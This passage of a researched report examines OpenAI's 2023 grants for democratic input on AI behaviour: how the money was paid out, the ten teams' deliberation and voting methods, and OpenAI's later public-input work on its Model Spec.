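The teams also received more than OpenAI had advertised. Reuters' *OpenAI offers $100,000 grants for ideas on AI governance* (2023) described ten equal grants from a $1 million fund, and OpenAI still reported $100,000 a team in January 2024. Based on the matches above, the teams received between $104,000 and $110,046, an average of about $108,000. OpenAI gave no reason for the difference. Universities often add a charge for overheads, which might explain why they received more than $100,000, but Energize AI,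 a company, received $106,000.

The University of Illinois announced a grant of $110,000 in August 2023, two months before the teams' reports were due, so the extra money was not simply a reward for good results. The university's School of Information Sciences also called Inclusive.AI a one-year project in *OpenAI-funded project aims to represent underserved groups in AI development* (2023), so at least one team planned to continue well past OpenAI's October deadline.

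### A grant that matches no team

OpenAI listed one more "Democratic AI Inputs Grant", of $100,000, to an organisation it called "AI to Benefit People". None of the ten teams had that name. The listed tax number and San Francisco street address match those in Partnership on AI's *Form 990 (2024)* (2026), so the payee was the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that works with organisations from different sectors on the development of AI. Its full legal name is Partnership on AI to Benefit People and Society.

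The purpose of the Partnership on AI's grant is unclear. The Partnership may have done separate work on public input, or OpenAI may have mislabelled the grant. The Partnership could also have received the money on behalf of a team that had no legal entity. That team would most likely be Collective Dialogues, and the grant to the American individual would then be unrelated to the program. Nothing in the return supports this explanation, but because it is possible, the match between that individual and Collective Dialogues remains an inference. If the Partnership's grant was an eleventh one, the program cost $1,180,046.

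### Where the money went

Based on the matches in the table, about 70% of the teams' money went to payees in the United States. Three of the six American organisations had addresses in Massachusetts. OpenAI made no payments in Africa, Latin America or South Asia, although it received applications from 113 countries. Ubuntu-AI worked with African artists and had a member at Makerere University in Uganda, but its grant went to the University of Michigan, and the return does not show how the team divided it. Without a breakdown of the applications, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the committee preferred American teams or more Americans applied.

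The program made up about 41% of the $2.64 million that OpenAI, Inc. gave away in 2023. The nonprofit's largest grant to a single recipient that year was $395,000 to New York University, for work on ethics and journalism. In 2022 it had given $363,333 in total, about a third of what it paid the ten teams. ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, a summary of the nonprofit's tax filings, lists its spending as $51.5 million in 2018 and $2.9 million in 2023.

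The teams may have received more than these figures show. OpenAI reported no non-cash help to the organisations it named, but also wrote that it had provided over $15 million in grants and credits for using its models in 2023. That is far more than the nonprofit's own grants, so most of it must have come from the companies the nonprofit controlled. The return does not name the recipients of the credits.

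OpenAI presented the grants as a project of its nonprofit, but the nonprofit reported only two employees and no spending on salaries in 2023. The OpenAI employees who ran the program and helped choose the winners as committee members therefore almost certainly worked for OpenAI's companies, whose products the new rules would govern.

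## Who were the ten teams, and what did OpenAI do with their work?

Most of the ten teams built online tools that let people propose rules for AI, react to other people's proposals and look for agreement. In January 2024 OpenAI published the teams' code and a list of lessons, and announced an internal team to build public input into its models. OpenAI has since changed some of its written rules after consulting about 1,000 people, but no public record connects a grant team's prototype to a released model.

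### Discussion and agreement across groups

Andrew Konya, co-founder of the online discussion platform Remesh, led Collective Dialogues with Lisa Schirch of the University of Notre Dame and Colin Irwin of the University of Liverpool. They wrote guidelines for how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. Konya and colleagues followed five steps, which for medical advice went like this:

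1. About 250 Americans learned about the issue, answered open questions in their own words and voted on some of each other's answers. Nobody could read every answer, so software estimated how each person would have voted on the rest.
2. The team ranked the answers by "bridging agreement", meaning an answer's support in whichever group liked it least. An answer that 90% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans support scores 40, so it ranks below one that 65% of each party support. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, turned the top answers into draft clauses, and the team chose which to keep.
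3. Experts whom the team knew personally or through contacts corrected the draft and pointed out gaps.
4. Another 250 people commented on the draft and gave reasons for and against it. The team revised it and collected the most popular reasons in a "citizens' statement".
5. A sample of 1,000 people read the policy and the statement, then voted on each clause and on the policy as a whole. GPT-4 also compared the policy with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and found no conflicts.

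| Topic | Participants in steps 1, 4 and 5 | Overall support | Lowest support in any demographic group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 250, 250, 1,000 | 75% | 70% |
| Wars and conflicts | 300, 300, 1,000 | 81% | 75% |
| Vaccines | 300, 300, 1,000 | 78% | 72% |

Under one medical clause, an assistant must not suggest that a user may be dying unless it is urging them to call for help in an emergency. Under a vaccine clause, it must trust medical journals over pharmaceutical companies where the two conflict. The agreement on vaccines across party lines is impressive, but participants voted on a single document that the team had built to attract agreement, and they might have preferred a rival draft. Konya and colleagues acknowledged that the method also cannot settle questions on which there is no consensus but somebody must still decide. They added that biased facilitators could damage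 the process, since the team picked the clauses, the experts and the teaching materials.

Participants in Collective Dialogues communicated only in writing, through the platform. Deliberation at Scale, a Dutch team that later became the company Dembrane, used video calls instead. It randomly assigned members of a representative sample to groups of three or four, and an AI facilitator helped each group agree on principles. Team members told Moats and Ganguly that the facilitator could be clunky, but that participants mostly enjoyed the calls and felt they had learned something. Most participants also wanted the public to have a say in AI, according to Innovation Origins' *What did OpenAI think of it?*, though people who volunteer for such a call probably already hold that view.

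Rappler, the Philippine news site, combined online focus groups run by an AI moderator with in-person groups run by people. Energize AI, a three-person team, built Aligned, a platform where many people judged guidelines for AI. The team borrowed the platform's scoring from Twitter's Community Notes.

Recursive Public, the partnership between Chatham House and vTaiwan, used Polis to ask people what AI governance should deal with first, and then explored one contentious question in more depth. Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues reported in *Recursive Public* (2023) that 528 people took part in an international group, 327 in a youth group and 212 in Taiwan. The international group was far from representative, since about 65% were men, 52% lived in the UK and half worked in or around AI.

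Its members agreed easily on priorities, with at least 70% of voters supporting 307 of their 389 statements. The youth group discussed whether AI should change its answers on subjects such as women's rights to suit local culture, and only 2 of its 51 statements had that much support. The team concluded that consensus on broad questions may break down over narrower decisions. That is plausible, but the two groups also had different members, and in Taiwan 43 of 75 statements on the same subject passed 70%.

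In one discussion of local culture, statements that AI should follow universal principles received 281 votes in favour and 86 against, while statements that it should adapt to local norms received 255 in favour and 104 against. A company could cite either result to justify its policy, so such general agreement can settle little. A more specific statement, that ChatGPT should obey a country's laws even if the country does not respect human rights, lost by 195 votes to 74.

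### Values and cases

Two teams tried to avoid vague principles by starting from particular requests. The Meaning Alignment Institute, which ran Democratic Fine-Tuning, asked 500 Americans how ChatGPT should respond to divisive questions, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. A chatbot questioned each participant about the reason behind their answer. For example, someone who said the girl should talk to a religious leader might want her to have a wise mentor. The chatbot wrote up this reason as a "values card", which the participant could edit.

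Participants then read AI-written stories about people who had moved from one value to another, and judged whether each person had become wiser. Where most agreed that the person had and few thought the reverse, the team linked the two cards in a map it called a "moral graph". The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT* reports that 71 links had enough votes to be considered, and that the team dropped only two because participants disagreed about the direction. The team also found that 75% of participants gained substantial respect for people across the political divide.

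The stories may have contributed to the agreement, because each presented the change as an insight. In one, a parent who used to value discipline "realizes" that curiosity covers everything she needs. Moats and Ganguly argued separately that values may become less useful for deciding what a model should do as they become more universal. The Institute expected satisfaction to fall once people used a model trained on the graph and disliked some of the results.

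Case Law for AI Policy, from the University of Washington, worked from example cases, as courts do when they rely on precedent. Team member Kevin Feng explained the method in OpenAI's *Collective Alignment* (2024), a talk for the OpenAI Forum. The team collected 33 requests for legal advice, some from Reddit and some written by an attorney on the team. It showed 20 legal experts possible AI responses, and the experts listed the facts that would change what counts as a good response.

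Suppose a user wants to evict a guest who has overstayed and has hit him. Legal experts asked which state the user lived in and noted a possible criminal assault. A language model can then write new versions of the case with different facts, and people can judge the best response to each. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) identifies the main benefit as more specific guidance than a general principle can give. The drawback is that people have to judge a great many cases. The early judgments came from legal experts, and the team's paper, *Case Repositories* (2023), left most of the work with laypeople for later. It also acknowledged that case law is mainly a Western legal practice.

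### Voting, representation and payment

The Harvard-led Generative Social Choice team wanted a short list of statements that fairly represented the whole range of opinion, rather than one position that everyone could accept. *Generative Social Choice* (2023), by Fish, Gölz and colleagues, defines fairness precisely. If *n* people share *k* statements, each statement stands for about *n/k* people. The list is unfair if, for some rating level *θ*, a group of at least *n/k* people would all rate another statement at *θ* or above but all rate their assigned statements below *θ*.

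With 100 people and five statements, any 20 people who share a view therefore have a claim to be represented. The method searches for the statement and group of 20 people for which the lowest rating within the group is highest. It assigns the statement to those 20, sets them aside and repeats the search among the other 80. A language model writes the candidate statements and predicts how each person would rate them. The team proved that the method produces a fair list if the model does both jobs perfectly, then tested how well a real model does them.

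The team surveyed 100 Americans about abortion policy and drew up five statements, then matched each of 100 other people to one of them. Of this second group, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". This is strong evidence that the five statements described opinion well, but a developer would still have to decide which of the conflicting positions to build into a model.

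Inclusive.AI, led from the University of Illinois, worked with people with disabilities in the United States and people from the Global South. A chatbot moderated their discussions of what AI should value. Participants then voted, sometimes by spreading tokens across several statements to show how strongly they felt. Moats and Ganguly reported that satisfaction with the voting methods did not differ significantly between the two groups, but did differ between people who trusted AI and people who distrusted it, which is a difficulty for a process moderated by AI. A later paper on the platform, *Aligning AI with Public Values* (2024), explores governance through a "decentralized autonomous organization", an online body whose members vote with digital tokens.

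Ubuntu-AI, overseen by Ron Eglash of the University of Michigan, designed a platform where African artists could supply images and descriptions of their work, consent to their use in training AI, and be paid. The team wanted to trace each generated image back to the artists whose work had contributed to it. Moats and Ganguly thought it was the only team to work out how an affected community could have some ownership of what a model produces. Of the ten teams, it therefore came closest to answering Boucher's complaint that OpenAI had offered the public influence without ownership.

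### How the projects compared with the call

Three teams clearly reached the minimum of 500 participants. Collective Dialogues had at least 1,500 in each run, Recursive Public had 1,067 across its three groups, and Democratic Fine-Tuning had exactly 500. The Case Law workshops involved 20 experts and the abortion trial 200 people, though both teams may have run other tests. OpenAI's project list (2023) gives no participant numbers, so it doesn't show whether the other five teams reached the minimum.

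The projects covered scalability best of OpenAI's eight review factors. Collective Dialogues took about two weeks per policy, whereas a citizens' assembly can take months. Several teams also measured what participants thought of the process, and Inclusive.AI and Generative Social Choice paid close attention to minority opinions. The projects provided less evidence on robustness. Recursive Public recruited through newsletters, social media and personal contacts, which an organised group could easily exploit.

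The results were also hard to put into practice. Konya and colleagues admitted that policies would often need tighter definitions and more careful handling of unusual cases before they could be used. Case Law addressed this problem most directly, but one team told Moats and Ganguly that OpenAI preferred results in the form of principles.

The projects also interpreted deliberation more loosely than OpenAI had. Participants in Democratic Fine-Tuning spent most of their time alone with a chatbot, much as in Altman's idea of direct democracy. In Collective Dialogues, people could read each other's views, and the organisers asked some of them before and after the session whether the public had useful insights for guiding AI. The share who said yes rose every time, though some participants may have said yes out of politeness because the organisers had just asked them for those insights.

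### What OpenAI said it learned

In its January 2024 update, OpenAI listed among its lessons that many teams found public opinion changed often, "even day-to-day", but it gave no figures. A random sample of 300 people has a margin of error of nearly six percentage points, so two samples taken on successive days can differ noticeably even if nobody changes their mind. If the changes were real, though, a single consultation would go out of date quickly. Participants in Collective Dialogues seemed to expect this, since on average 85% supported a clause calling for regular updates to the policy.

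OpenAI also reported that people recruited online tended to be more optimistic about AI, and that optimists were more supportive of how AI models behave. This affects the program's best results. Collective Dialogues matched its sample to the US census, but a sample can have the right mix of ages, races and parties and still contain too many optimists. OpenAI highlighted the team's finding that every guideline had over 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents, but support could well be lower among Americans who avoid the internet.

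Most teams had serious difficulty recruiting people with limited access to digital technology. Rappler also found that speech recognition tools, including OpenAI's Whisper, transcribed Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon, three major Philippine languages, poorly. An AI summary of a discussion based on a bad transcript will misrepresent the speakers, even if the team chose them carefully.

Some participants were nervous about AI writing policy, but Collective Dialogues found that people considered the process legitimate when it included human steps, such as experts editing the AI's clauses or a final public vote.

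### The Collective Alignment team

In the same update, OpenAI promised to form a "Collective Alignment" team of researchers and engineers. The team would build a system for collecting public input and encoding it in OpenAI's models, and run pilots to incorporate the grant prototypes into that work. It began with two members, researcher Tyna Eloundou and product manager Teddy Lee.

VentureBeat asked whether this was "more than a PR stunt", after a public relations representative emailed its reporter about the new team. Eloundou acknowledged that many would call the goal a "moonshot" and promised to give it "our best shot". Lee compared it to democracy, which takes continual effort and is never finished. Both may have been sincere, but the answer depends more on whether OpenAI would give their findings any weight.

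Lee spoke more openly about OpenAI's motives in his April 2024 talk. He argued that no small group can be trusted to choose for humanity, but also that models suited to local cultures would sell better and that models that behaved as people wanted might spare OpenAI harsher legislation. OpenAI therefore had a business reason to use what it learned, but a much weaker one to follow the public's wishes when doing so would cost it money.

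Lee also said the team was incorporating "a number of the grant prototypes" into OpenAI's development and deployment processes. He described a process for mental health questions. Experts would review sample cases and identify what mattered in them, members of the public would vote on the outcomes they wanted, and the experts would then draft specific behaviours. The public might decide, for instance, whether a chatbot should send a distressed user to a human professional or keep talking. This use of cases closely resembles the Case Law method. Lee did not name a model trained this way.

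At the same event, Ovadya, the adviser who also worked with Collective Dialogues, mentioned "reviewing all the applications". He may have been speaking loosely, but the remark suggests that he saw that team's proposal.

The grantees who spoke to Moats and Ganguly were mostly happy with the program and said that OpenAI had not tried to steer their projects. But many also felt that the company was not very interested in the results, and some suspected that it already had a plan.

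### Public input to the Model Spec

OpenAI's later work on public input centred on the Model Spec, the document it has used since May 2024 to set out how its models should behave. OpenAI said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) that pilot studies with about 1,000 people had "directly informed some modifications". It did not say which ones and conceded that the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

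OpenAI gave a much fuller account in August, in *Collective alignment* (2025). It recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States, all able to read English. Each person reviewed between 5 and 20 requests on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible responses to each and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had a model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

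The 80% figure is hard to interpret because OpenAI had trained the ranking model on data about human preferences. That training may partly explain why the model's rankings matched people's, regardless of the Model Spec's instructions. OpenAI listed this among the study's limitations.

Where people and the model disagreed, OpenAI had an AI system look for patterns and test new wording, and separately had a researcher read the responses and propose changes. The researcher noticed from one conversation that people would want the assistant to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the AI system missed.

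OpenAI's internal reviewers made the final decisions. They adopted some proposals, both clarifications and changes of principle. They deferred others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or practicality. For example, they considered whether looser rules might allow mass manipulation. OpenAI did not check the final proposals with the participants.

This was a modest version of what OpenAI had described in 2023. Participants ranked responses individually, without discussing them or deciding anything together, so the exercise did not meet OpenAI's definition of a democratic process. OpenAI also wrote that it was less likely to adopt changes to higher-level rules, especially platform-level ones. By 2025, the public had some influence over the defaults and the least over the hard bounds, though OpenAI had called for collective decisions on both in its February 2023 post.

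In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI said it was still investing in "public feedback mechanisms like collective alignment". Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a group of staff from across the company approves the final version. OpenAI did not mention a Collective Alignment team, and it is unclear whether one still exists. Eloundou was a core contributor to the August 2025 study, which OpenAI called a "research effort".

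Neither of OpenAI's 2025 posts credits a grant team or names a prototype. The August study asked people to judge responses to particular requests, as Case Law had proposed, but developers were already collecting such human ratings before the program began. Democratic Fine-Tuning had the most explicit plan to change a model. The Meaning Alignment Institute intended to train a version of ChatGPT on its moral graph, but turned to an open-source model for its next step, and Klingefjord, in *Wise AI*, raised $5,550 for the work.
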